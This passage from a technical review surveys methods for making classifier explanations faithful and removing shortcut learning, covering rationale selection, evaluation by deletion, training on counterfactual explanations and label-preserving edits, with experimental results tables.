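Plyler and colleagues fixed the selection at 10% of each review and measured precision, the share of selected words that people had also marked as evidence. In one control, they used the same language models to write new text for the original label. In the other, they replaced selected words with antonyms. Lei and colleagues had chosen the "less correlated" reviews to weaken the link between aspects.

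| Reviews | No copies | Same-label copies | Antonyms | Label-reversed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 12.3 | 39.8 |
| Beer appearance | 56.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| Beer smell | 45.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| Beer palate | 35.0 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 41.2 |
| Appearance, less correlated | 86.9 | 82.0 | 67.7 | 82.8 |
| Smell, less correlated | 79.7 | 83.6 | 9.3 | 86.7 |
| Palate, less correlated | 46.4 | 66.0 | 10.8 | 67.8 |

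Label-reversed copies gave the highest precision in six of seven cases. Same-label copies served as a control for the effect of the reversal itself. On the ordinary beer reviews, same-label copies lowered precision while reversed copies raised it, as the theory predicts. On the less correlated palate reviews, same-label copies gave nearly as large a gain as reversed copies, so the gain had little to do with weakening a shortcut.

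The results also varied a lot between runs. Without copies, the standard deviation for smell was 16 points, because some runs ended with a selector that had learned almost nothing. Part of the average gain comes from fewer of these failures. The predictor's accuracy changed little, rising from 79.5% to 81.8% for smell and falling from 76.4% to 73.3% for appearance. These figures come from reviews with the same correlations as the training data, so they don't measure accuracy when those correlations are absent.

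In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) add a loss that encourages the selector to choose matching rationales in an original and its reversed copy. They report larger gains on edited and out-of-distribution test sets than with human-written copies. When their program replaced 30% of a movie review, a separate classifier gave the intended label to 76% of the copies. Replacing 50% raised this to 93%, about the same as for human edits, but those copies keep much less of the surrounding text, and keeping that text is what weakens a shortcut.

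### Shortcuts that the selector creates

Cleaning the data doesn't prevent codes between the selector and the predictor. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a selector can create a correlation that the original data don't contain. Suppose every review has full stops, and early in training the selector happens to pick a full stop from 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. Full stops carry no information about the label, but a *selected* full stop now means a 60% chance that the review is positive. The predictor learns this, which rewards the selector for picking full stops in positive reviews even more often.

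In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each beer review, not to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews. Since nothing in the selector's training encouraged a code, the predictor had probably memorised many of the fragments. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a predictor can easily fit meaningless selections than that the two networks develop a code.

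Their attack is a more direct test. A third network, the attacker, selects words from a review so that the predictor outputs the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative one. Training alternates between two steps:

- The attacker learns to make the predictor output the opposite label.
- The selector and predictor learn as usual, and the predictor also learns to give each label a probability of 0.5 on the attacker's selections.

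The attacker usually succeeded against an ordinary select-then-predict model. When the predictor also trained on the attacks, the success rate fell to around 50%, roughly chance. The F-scores in the table measure how well the selected words match the evidence humans marked, with about 10% of words selected.

| Reviews | Ordinary training | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
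| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

On hotel service, the ordinary model's predictions were 97.5% accurate, although only about a third of its selected words were in the marked evidence. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for the text experiments, so the size of each gain is uncertain, but there was a gain in every comparison. The gains were smaller, between 0.2 and 6.9 points, when they added the attacker to a stronger method in which the selector and predictor share part of their network.

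An attack can succeed even when there is no code, because a negative review may contain real praise for the attacker to select. Training then pushes the predictor toward 1 (positive) when the selector picks praise from a positive review, and toward 0.5 when the attacker picks the same praise from a negative one. If both happen equally often, the predictor settles at the average, 0.75. It still classifies the positive review correctly, but with less confidence than the evidence warrants.

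### Scoring a model on deletions it was trained on

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both measured by deleting words, which leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data of a model trained only on complete texts. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine a classifier trained on the sentiment of single words, then tested by replacing the word with a blank. No training example contained a blank, so the classifier's output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting parameters.

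Their solution is to add a copy of every training text that has the original label but only a random 5% to 50% of the words. They call this "counterfactual training", although it reverses no labels. It made accuracy up to 22.9 points more robust on texts with words missing, but lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points.

The faithfulness scores often got much worse. When the same random search was used to find explanations, comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6 on a 100-point scale. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models get high scores partly because strange inputs make it easy to push their confidence to an extreme. But their training also lowers comprehensiveness directly, because it rewards a model for keeping its answer when most of the text is gone, and the two effects are hard to separate.

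Training that lowers the model's confidence after a deletion, or changes the label, has the opposite effect. If the test then deletes evidence in the same way, a high score shows only that the model has learned its training task, perhaps by detecting gaps in the text. This doubt applies to the fact-checking results for REAL.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a system can raise its comprehensiveness score by recognising deletions. The system puts a detector in front of a movie-review classifier. The classifier runs as usual unless the detector finds that a review's rationale has been removed, in which case the system gives the original label a probability of 0. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. With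 the detector, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than LIME's 0.38 without it.

Training only the explanation on deletions avoids part of the problem. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, train one model to classify complete texts and to mark the words behind its answer. They use texts with deletions to improve the marks but don't train the model to classify those texts, so the classifier has no direct incentive to recognise deletions. On movie reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.851, compared with 0.210 for a select-then-predict model. However, training still optimises the marks for much the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures, and the texts with deletions are as unusual as before.

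### Tests that don't repeat the training

Some tests check whether the positions of the selected words encode the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate classifier to guess the decision from these positions alone. For Lei and colleagues' model, it was right on 69% of movie reviews, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the selector and predictor had been trained separately, it was right on 54%. High accuracy shows that the positions carry information about the decision, but not that the predictor uses it.

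Another option is an independent evaluator. Jethani and colleagues trained one, EVAL-X, on inputs with random parts hidden, so it could not learn the selector's code. L2X's predictor had identified 96.0% of digits from single selected pixels, but EVAL-X identified only 11.4% from the same pixels. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way as EVAL-X. That predictor was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% on REAL-X's selections. Another common test, training a new model on the selected parts, would miss the problem because the new model can learn the code too.

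EVAL-X measures whether the selected parts predict the label, not whether the model used them. Hsia and colleagues took a classifier's answer for each review and listed the ten words most typical of that answer in the training data. They chose the words without checking which ones the classifier had used, but EVAL-X was still 83.7% accurate on them, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% for the words to pass the test.

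Researchers can use artificial data to check a rationale against a known rule. Jethani and colleagues used three existing artificial datasets in which one feature, like the troponin result, determines which of the others matter. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while three methods that train the selector and predictor together selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

For real text, the most independent tests use complete texts. People who had no part in making the training data can rewrite the evidence in some reviews and an equally long irrelevant passage in others. Only rewriting the evidence should change the prediction. For the beer reviews, it would be enough to collect reviews of beers that smell good and taste bad, or the reverse. A model that predicts the smell rating from comments about taste would get most of them wrong, whatever words its selector displays.

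## Training on counterfactual explanations of the model itself

A counterfactual explanation is an edited copy of an input, so it can serve as a training example. A program can compute thousands of them without anyone marking evidence or rewriting text. But the edits change whatever the model relies on, which may be a shortcut, so the effect of training on them depends on their labels.

### How the search works

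Most methods start from the original input x and look for an altered input x′ that makes this sum small:

search loss = −log p(target class | x′) + λ × distance(x, x′)

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in the target class, and the second keeps the change small. The program calculates how each feature affects the sum, moves x′ slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats until the model gives the target class a high enough probability.

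Take a linear classifier with two features, the evidence x₁ and a shortcut x₂, whose score for "positive" is x₁ + 2x₂. The input (−1, −1) scores −3, which corresponds to a 0.05 probability of being positive. If the distance is squared, it has no effect on the first step, because x′ still equals x. The first term moves each feature by (1 − p) times its weight, so with a step size of 1,

x′ = (−1, −1) + 0.95 × (1, 2) = (−0.05, 0.90)

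The score is now 1.75 and the probability 0.85. The prediction has changed, and the shortcut has changed twice as much as the evidence. If distance is instead measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the closest counterfactual changes only the shortcut. Raising x₂ by 1.5, to (−1, 0.5), brings the score to 0, whereas x₁ alone would have to rise by 3.

In photographs, the same procedure tends to produce pixel changes too small for people to see. Methods for images therefore often use a generative network to keep the altered image realistic.

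### Which label the altered input should get

Suppose again that 90 of 100 waterbirds and 10 of 100 landbirds are on water, and a classifier uses only the background. It gets 180 of the 200 pictures right. For each of these 180, the search swaps the background, which gives 90 waterbirds on land and 90 landbirds on water. Each edited copy could get the label the model predicts for it, the original label, or a label chosen by a person who looks at it.

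The table shows how often the bird and the background match the label, counting originals and copies together. The last two columns assume a better classifier, for which half of the edits change the bird but not the background.

| Label on the copies | Bird | Background | Bird, half the edits change it | Background, same case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Model's new prediction | 53% | 95% | 76% | 71% |
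| Original label | 100% | 47% | 76% | 71% |
| Person's verdict | 100% | 47% | 100% | 47% |

Labeling each edited image with the model's new prediction reinforces the shortcut, because every waterbird on land gets the label "landbird". Keeping the original label corrects the shortcut, but only while the edits leave the bird unchanged. As the classifier improves, its counterfactuals start to change the bird, which makes the original label wrong. A person can label the images correctly in both cases, but has to look at every one.

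### Training only on wrong labels

Two experiments used the model's new prediction as the label and still produced classifiers that worked. The first used adversarial examples, which are inputs with barely visible changes that make a classifier predict the wrong class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) chose a target class for each training photograph, altered the pixels slightly until a trained classifier predicted that class, and labelled the photograph as that class. A person looking at the new training set would see, for example, dogs labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier on only these examples and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

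| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to "non-robust" features, patterns that help predict the class in ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can reverse. The alteration adds such patterns for "cat" to a picture of a dog, so the label "cat" matches the patterns even though the visible animal is a dog. With fixed targets, the visible animal also predicts the label, but this relationship is wrong for the test photographs, which may be why accuracy is lower.

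Part of the effect may arise because, with random targets, the alteration can also make the visible features slightly more like the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on such features alone and reached 23.5% accuracy, compared with 6.8% when the targets were fixed. Changing a model's prediction is also not enough to make a useful training example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one model but not others, and that don't teach a new model anything useful.

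Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations aren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, had it label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace attributes this to the wrong labels leaking information about the first model. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a first model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass "frog". The second model learns the same association, so a shortcut can pass from one model to the next. The association helps on the test because many frogs are photographed against green.

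*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports the opposite effect. It uses the same design, except that the alterations are plausible counterfactuals, which change few pixels and stay close to real data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.97% with ordinary training to 76.05%, although the new classifier never trained on an unaltered picture.

Random labels alone can't explain the gain from plausible counterfactuals, because adversarial examples and ordinary counterfactuals in the same study also had random labels and produced no such gain. Random labels may still contribute, since if the program draws the target class at random, pictures with water get each label about equally often, and any water that the edit leaves in place doesn't predict the label. The plausible counterfactuals were both more realistic and limited to fewer pixels,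 but the study didn't test these two properties separately. The limit on pixels may have helped by forcing the search to alter the bird, since changing a few pixels can't turn a lake into a forest.

The labels are also ambiguous, because the paper describes the target both as random and as different from the true label. With only two classes, the second rule reverses every label, so most pictures with water become "landbird". A classifier could then learn the background shortcut in reverse, as it can from pictures with the birds erased, which could partly offset the original shortcut. The reversed shortcut can't explain the whole result, since any rule that uses only the background gets some groups almost entirely wrong. The new classifier must have learned something about birds, but it is unclear how much less it relies on the background.

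### A teacher that judges each edit

In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Bender, Anders and colleagues had a teacher judge the model's counterfactuals. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.) They began with a model that classifies follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, in tissue from rat ovaries. A "primordial" follicle has one layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, and a "growing" one has more. The model was accurate, and its saliency maps didn't show what it relied on, but its counterfactuals showed that it relied on size. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the counterfactual search made the follicle bigger instead of adding cells.

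Follicle size is a strong shortcut here. In a later version of the data, 1,235 of 1,507 follicles are either small and primordial or large and growing, so size alone gives the right label for 82% of them. A saliency map is poorly suited to finding this shortcut, because it highlights the follicle whether the model uses the follicle's size or its cells.

The method works in rounds:

1. For each image, choose another class and search for a counterfactual.
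2. A teacher compares the image with its counterfactual and decides whether the evidence has changed.
3. If it has, the copy gets the new label. If only something else has changed, the copy keeps the original label.
4. Retrain the model on the enlarged data and repeat.

The search continues until the model gives the new class a probability of 0.8, because training on a copy right at the boundary between the classes would move that boundary very little. The teacher doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance.

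The algorithm in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds only the copies whose evidence hasn't changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that some counterfactuals fall into groups that are already large, so adding them would make the imbalance worse. For example, if a classifier relies mainly on the background, an edit that turns a waterbird into a landbird usually has to turn the water into land as well, which produces one more landbird on land.

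The next table shows accuracy averaged over four groups (each of the two classes, with and without the shortcut). As a control, the researchers also trained on images altered at random by the same kind of generative network the search uses.

| Evidence | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Random alterations | Judged counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 |
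| Smile | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Cancer cells | Hospital's scanner and stain | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Layers of cells | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

The gains are large. The method also worked on the squares and smiles when the shortcut matched the label in every training image. The counterfactual search creates images where the two disagree, whereas methods that give more weight to such exceptions can't work here because the training set has none.

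However, the teacher in most of these experiments was an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data without the shortcut. The 2023 paper points out that anyone who had such data should train the model on it directly. The figures therefore show the effect of nearly perfect verdicts rather than human ones. On the squares, with a weaker shortcut, human verdicts also improved the model, though less than the oracle's. For the follicles, the 2023 study used human verdicts on three rounds of 100 counterfactuals. The search then began removing cells instead of shrinking the follicle, but the study gives no accuracy figures for this test.

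Random verdicts reduced accuracy on the squares to chance, which shows that correct verdicts matter. In visual question answering, by contrast, random cues worked as well as human ones. Keeping the original label on every copy would be a more informative control, because it would show how much of the gain requires a teacher. Bender and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The method also depends on which program searches for the counterfactuals. With three older programs, accuracy on the cancer images was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before. If a program can't produce an edit that changes the shortcut, the teacher has nothing to correct.

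The researchers decide when to stop by measuring "feedback accuracy", the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the evidence has changed. In a 2023 test on photographs of faces, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on balanced data, while accuracy on ordinary validation images, which contain the shortcut, fell.

### Counterfactual training

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) aim instead to give a rejected loan applicant a counterfactual that is plausible, meaning it resembles applicants who repaid their loans, and that doesn't require impossible changes such as becoming younger. They train the model so that an ordinary search finds such counterfactuals, rather than designing a better search.

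During training, the program repeatedly picks some training examples, a target class for each, and a real example x⁺ from that class. It searches for a counterfactual x′ and then updates the model to reduce

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × contrast + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × size penalty

Here the cross-entropy covers only the original data. If s is the model's raw score for the target class, the other terms are:

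- **Contrast:** s(x′) − s(x⁺). Reducing it lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real example's. The two effects balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples.
- **Adversarial loss:** the cross-entropy on an early stage of the search, before any feature has changed by more than a small limit. This slightly altered input keeps its original label.
- **Size penalty:** the average of s(x⁺)² + s(x′)², which stops the scores from growing without limit.

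The model learns only that the finished, unlabeled counterfactual is a less typical member of the target class than a real example.

To protect a feature that people can't change, such as age, the search leaves it fixed, and the program copies the counterfactual's age into the real example before calculating the contrast. For a linear model, the contrast changes each feature's weight in proportion to x⁺ − x′. Suppose a real successful applicant has a debt of 1 and an age of 5 on some common scale, and the counterfactual has a debt of 2 and an age of 3. Training then lowers the weight of debt by 1 unit and raises the weight of age by 2, so age counts more towards approval. If age is protected, both ages are 3, and only the weight of debt changes.

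Altmeyer and colleagues prove that protecting a feature makes a linear classifier less sensitive to it relative to the other features. The proof assumes that features are uncorrelated and normally distributed within each class, with the same variances across classes, and that at least one changeable feature distinguishes the classes. The result is only relative, since using a protected feature such as age can still reduce the cross-entropy loss. The researchers acknowledge that other features may also act as proxies for it.

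Someone who already knows about a shortcut could protect it in the same way. If the shortcut is unknown, training could make the classifier rely on it more or less. The proof treats the counterfactual as a typical member of its original class, in which case the contrast strengthens every unprotected feature that differs between the classes, including shortcuts. But in a finished counterfactual, the shortcut has already changed. In the earlier example, the counterfactual requiring the smallest change was (−1, 0.5). If a real positive example is (1, 1), the contrast raises the weight of the evidence by 2 units and the weight of the shortcut by only 0.5, so the classifier relies relatively less on the shortcut. Altmeyer and colleagues didn't test their models on data where a shortcut fails, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger in practice.

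The experiments compared small networks trained with and without the method on nine datasets. Implausibility is the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the target class, and cost is the total change needed to alter the prediction. The protected feature was age, except on MNIST (handwritten digits), where the top and bottom rows of pixels were protected.

| Dataset | Fall in implausibility | Fall in cost | Sensitivity to protected feature, before and after |
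|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.74, 0.48 |
| California housing | 10.7% | 44.2% | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | −18.2% | 0.20, 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 66.0% | 0.16, 0.71 |
| MNIST | 6.4% | −35.1% | 0.35, 0.17 |

The changes for Adult in the first two columns aren't statistically significant. Over all nine datasets, including four artificial ones, implausibility fell by 15.6% on average and cost by 18.5%. Cost is a poor guide to whether protection worked. It fell most on Give Me Some Credit, where the model became over four times as sensitive to age, and rose on the credit card data, where sensitivity to age dropped to zero.

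The search also failed more often after counterfactual training. On Adult, it reached the target class in 99% of cases before the training and 68% after. The plausibility figures cover only successful searches, so some of the improvement may come from excluding the hard cases. Altmeyer and colleagues respond that longer searches would succeed more often, and that a counterfactual is of little use to an applicant if it requires very large changes.

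Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. On adversarial examples, the new models were much more accurate than the ordinary ones, some of which had almost zero accuracy. The contrast and the adversarial loss each improved robustness on its own, and using them together worked best.

### More faithful or only more plausible

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it agrees with what the model has learned about the target class, and plausible if it agrees with the real data. They argue that plausibility should come from the model, not the search method. A search designed to return only realistic counterfactuals can find them even when tiny, meaningless changes would also fool the model, so its results look reassuring but hide how the model behaves.

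Their best results came from ECCCo, a search method designed for faithfulness. A method that uses a separate generative network to make counterfactuals realistic worked less well, probably because its counterfactuals reflect that network more than the model. Counterfactual training therefore changes the model so that faithful explanations are also more plausible, rather than making explanations more faithful. Ilyas and colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while models rely on non-robust features, and that training has to change this reliance.

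But a counterfactual that resembles real data may still fail to reveal that the model uses a shortcut. If most real waterbirds are on water, a realistic counterfactual for a landbird on land is a waterbird on water, and the classifier may have responded only to the water. The plausibility measures can't detect the shortcut because they compare counterfactuals with data that contain it.

Bender and colleagues ask the teacher a more useful question, whether the evidence changed. They present the change from resizing follicles to removing cells as a sign that the model's strategy improved. Each counterfactual changes the model's prediction, so it is faithful to that extent. But many edits could have changed the prediction, and the search program may produce some kinds more often for reasons unrelated to the model. Feedback accuracy would then be high even if the model still used the shortcut.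 The accuracy figures for the four groups are better evidence, because they come from images that the search program didn't make.

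## Editing the shortcut and keeping the label

A label-preserving edit changes a suspected shortcut, such as the grass under a cow, without changing the evidence for the label. Training on the edited copies rewards the classifier for making the same predictions as it does for the originals.

### Switching the view of a chest X-ray

Hospitals take chest X-rays from two directions. In the PA view, the beam enters through the patient's back, usually while the patient stands. In the AP view, it enters through the chest, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The view can be correlated with effusion (fluid around the lungs), so a classifier may use it to guess the diagnosis even though it isn't a sign of effusion.

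Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, selected X-rays so that this shortcut had three strengths. The bias level is roughly the share of effusion cases with the PA view.

| Bias level | AP X-rays with effusion | PA X-rays with effusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% |

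At the highest level, the rule "effusion if the view is PA" is right for 97% of the 5,904 X-rays. To break the link between view and diagnosis, an image generator converts each X-ray into a pattern of noise, using the recorded view, sex, age and diagnosis. It then regenerates the X-ray from the same noise with only the view switched. The noise should preserve everything else about the patient, so the copy keeps the original's diagnosis.

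When every X-ray also has a copy with the view switched, each view contains all 695 effusion cases once, either as an original or as a copy. Effusion is then present in 11.8% of the X-rays in each view, so the view no longer predicts the diagnosis.

Xing and colleagues compared four ways of training a classifier:

- ordinary training on the biased set
- duplicating X-rays from the rare combinations of view and diagnosis
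- adding randomly cropped, rotated, recoloured or partly erased copies
- adding copies with the view switched

The last three used training sets of the same size. The change rate in the table is the share of predictions that change when the view of a test X-ray is switched. The other columns are for the highest bias level. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing. The last column is the difference in AUC between real AP and real PA X-rays.

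| Training | Change rate, bias 0.50 | Bias 0.75 | Bias 0.95 | AUC, real X-rays | AUC, switched X-rays | Gap between views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 70.3 | 53.1 | 8.4 |
| Duplicates | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 73.4 | 58.1 | 3.0 |
| Random alterations | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 71.4 | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| View switched | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 71.2 | 68.3 | 7.1 |

Only training with switched views kept the change rate low at every bias level. At the highest level, just 31 AP X-rays showed effusion, so duplication had few images to copy. But on real X-rays, the four strategies were about equally accurate, given standard deviations of two to four points, and the gap between views was smallest with duplicates. Switched views showed a clear advantage only on generated images. Xing and colleagues don't report accuracy for the real subgroups where the view is misleading,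 which would be a stronger test.

If the same generator had made both the training and the audit images, a classifier could have passed the audit by learning to ignore the marks it leaves. The researchers therefore used a second version of the generator for the audit. For the training images, they adapted only the part that responds to the view. For the audit, they also adapted the part that encodes and draws the X-ray. Both versions start from the same pretrained network, so they may still leave some of the same marks.

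The switch can also reveal a shortcut before anyone tries to remove it. Over ten bias levels, the change rate of ordinary classifiers rose from 11% to 47%, while their AUC on real X-rays stayed between 72 and 84. The effect of flipping or recolouring the X-rays stayed about the same across bias levels, so the rise wasn't just a reaction to altered images.

Whether the edits preserve the diagnosis is less certain. With one version of the generator, a separate classifier recovered the original effusion label from 72.6% of X-rays after a switch of view, 80.7% after a change of sex and 82.7% after a change of age. Much of this error comes from the classifier itself, but the lower figure for view suggests that switching the view sometimes also alters the signs of effusion.

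### Comparing ways to remove a shortcut

The method in which a teacher judges a classifier's counterfactuals also trains on label-preserving edits, because it adds only the copies whose evidence hasn't changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares it with four methods that don't edit images. Deep feature reweighting retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO gives more weight to high-loss groups. The other two find a direction in the network's internal vectors that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for sensitivity to it.

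The study uses five datasets and deliberately makes the task hard by limiting four of them to 1,000 images for training and validation. In the two-sided version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the one-sided version, it matches in 98% of the images of one class and half of those of the other. Each rare group then has eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, the ovarian follicles, keeps its natural imbalance. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups.

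| Dataset | Before | Judged edits | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| Smiles, two-sided | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Smiles, one-sided | 59.4 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 |
| Blond hair, two-sided | 72.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
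| Blond hair, one-sided | 76.2 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Cancer cells, two-sided | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Cancer cells, one-sided | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

Judged edits gave the highest accuracy in six of the nine settings. They did not help on the one-sided cancer images, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

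Some of the conditions favoured judged edits. The teacher was again a network trained on balanced data. Reweighting works best with images set aside before the first training, but it had none here. One of the two researchers, Sidney Bender, also helped develop the judged-edit method. But the four rival methods received the true group of every image, which judged edits don't need. When the researchers tried to infer the groups automatically, they got usable labels in only five of the nine settings.

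### Faster edits, and finding out what to edit

The search for counterfactuals used in that comparison takes up to a minute per image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, replaced it with a single calculation:

1. A pretrained vision model turns the image into a vector.
2. A dictionary lists directions in which the vector can move, each ideally corresponding to one concept, such as hair colour. The program moves the vector along one direction, as far as the values found in real images allow.
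3. A generative network turns the new vector back into an image and keeps details that the vector doesn't record, such as pose.

On three of their six datasets, they compared the new edits with SCE, the strongest of the slow methods, and trained on the judged results. Gain is the share of the gap to 100% accuracy that training closes, so a rise in average group accuracy from 57% to 64% is a gain of 7/43, or 16%.

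| Task | Shortcut | New edits per second | SCE edits per second | Gain, new edits | Gain, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background | 47.8 | 0.02 | 77.0 | 90.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 14.3 | 0.02 | 35.5 | 23.4 |
| Cancer cells | Hospital | 0.35 | 0.02 | 35.0 | 22.2 |

The new method is 17 to 2,400 times faster, but SCE gives better results on the squares. SCE's results for hair and cancer come from one run each, and the gain from the new edits on the cancer images varied by about ten points between runs.

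Since every edit follows a known direction, a teacher can also give one verdict per direction instead of one per image. On the squares, this worked as well as separate verdicts (80.1 against 79.2), but for blond hair it reduced the gain from 32.7 to 20.9, because some directions mixed hair colour with other features.

The same dictionary can help find a shortcut. The program edits images along many directions and ranks each direction by how often its edits change the classifier's prediction. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, rail tracks and graffiti ranked high. Training on edits of the tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This gain is small, because only 28 of the test photographs of freight cars show tracks and classifying one more of them correctly would add 0.9 points. Bender and colleagues also note that many of the track edits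 redrew the whole scene.

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK has a language model read unlabelled training examples and write candidate patterns as small programs that return true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, then edits them out to test whether the classifier uses them, as described earlier. It retrains the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of examples with and without each pattern, rather than on the edited texts. This raised accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, by up to 12.6 points. On a collection of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as when people had labelled the groups. For sentiment, UNMASK found no pattern that the classifiers relied on, and retraining on the suspected patterns anyway didn't help.

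### When only some shortcuts are edited

Most data contain several shortcuts, and a developer may find only some of them. When edits change a shortcut and keep the label, the classifier may still rely on the shortcuts that nobody edited. Edits that reverse the label but change only part of the evidence can instead teach the classifier to neglect the rest of the evidence.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this with a linear model. Suppose that the evidence points to the correct label with probability p, that each shortcut does so with its own probability, and that the features are independent once the label is known. A logistic regression with unlimited data then gives each feature a vote of the size

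salience = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A feature that predicts the label correctly half the time has a salience of 0, and one that always predicts it correctly has infinite salience. If every training example has a randomly chosen background, the background is right half the time and no longer influences the classifier's prediction.

Now suppose a bird is recognisable in 75% of the pictures and points to the wrong species in the rest. A watermark matches the label in 80% of the pictures and the background in 85%. The saliences are 1.10 for the bird, 1.39 for the watermark and 1.73 for the background. For pictures in which the bird is recognisable,

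margin = 1.10 + votes of unedited shortcuts that match the label − votes of unedited shortcuts that mislead

The prediction is correct if the margin is above zero.

| What misleads | No edits | Background edited | Watermark edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.22 | 2.48 | 2.83 | 1.10 |
| Watermark only | 1.45 | −0.29 | 2.83 | 1.10 |
| Background only | 0.75 | 2.48 | −0.64 | 1.10 |
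| Both | −2.02 | −0.29 | −0.64 | 1.10 |

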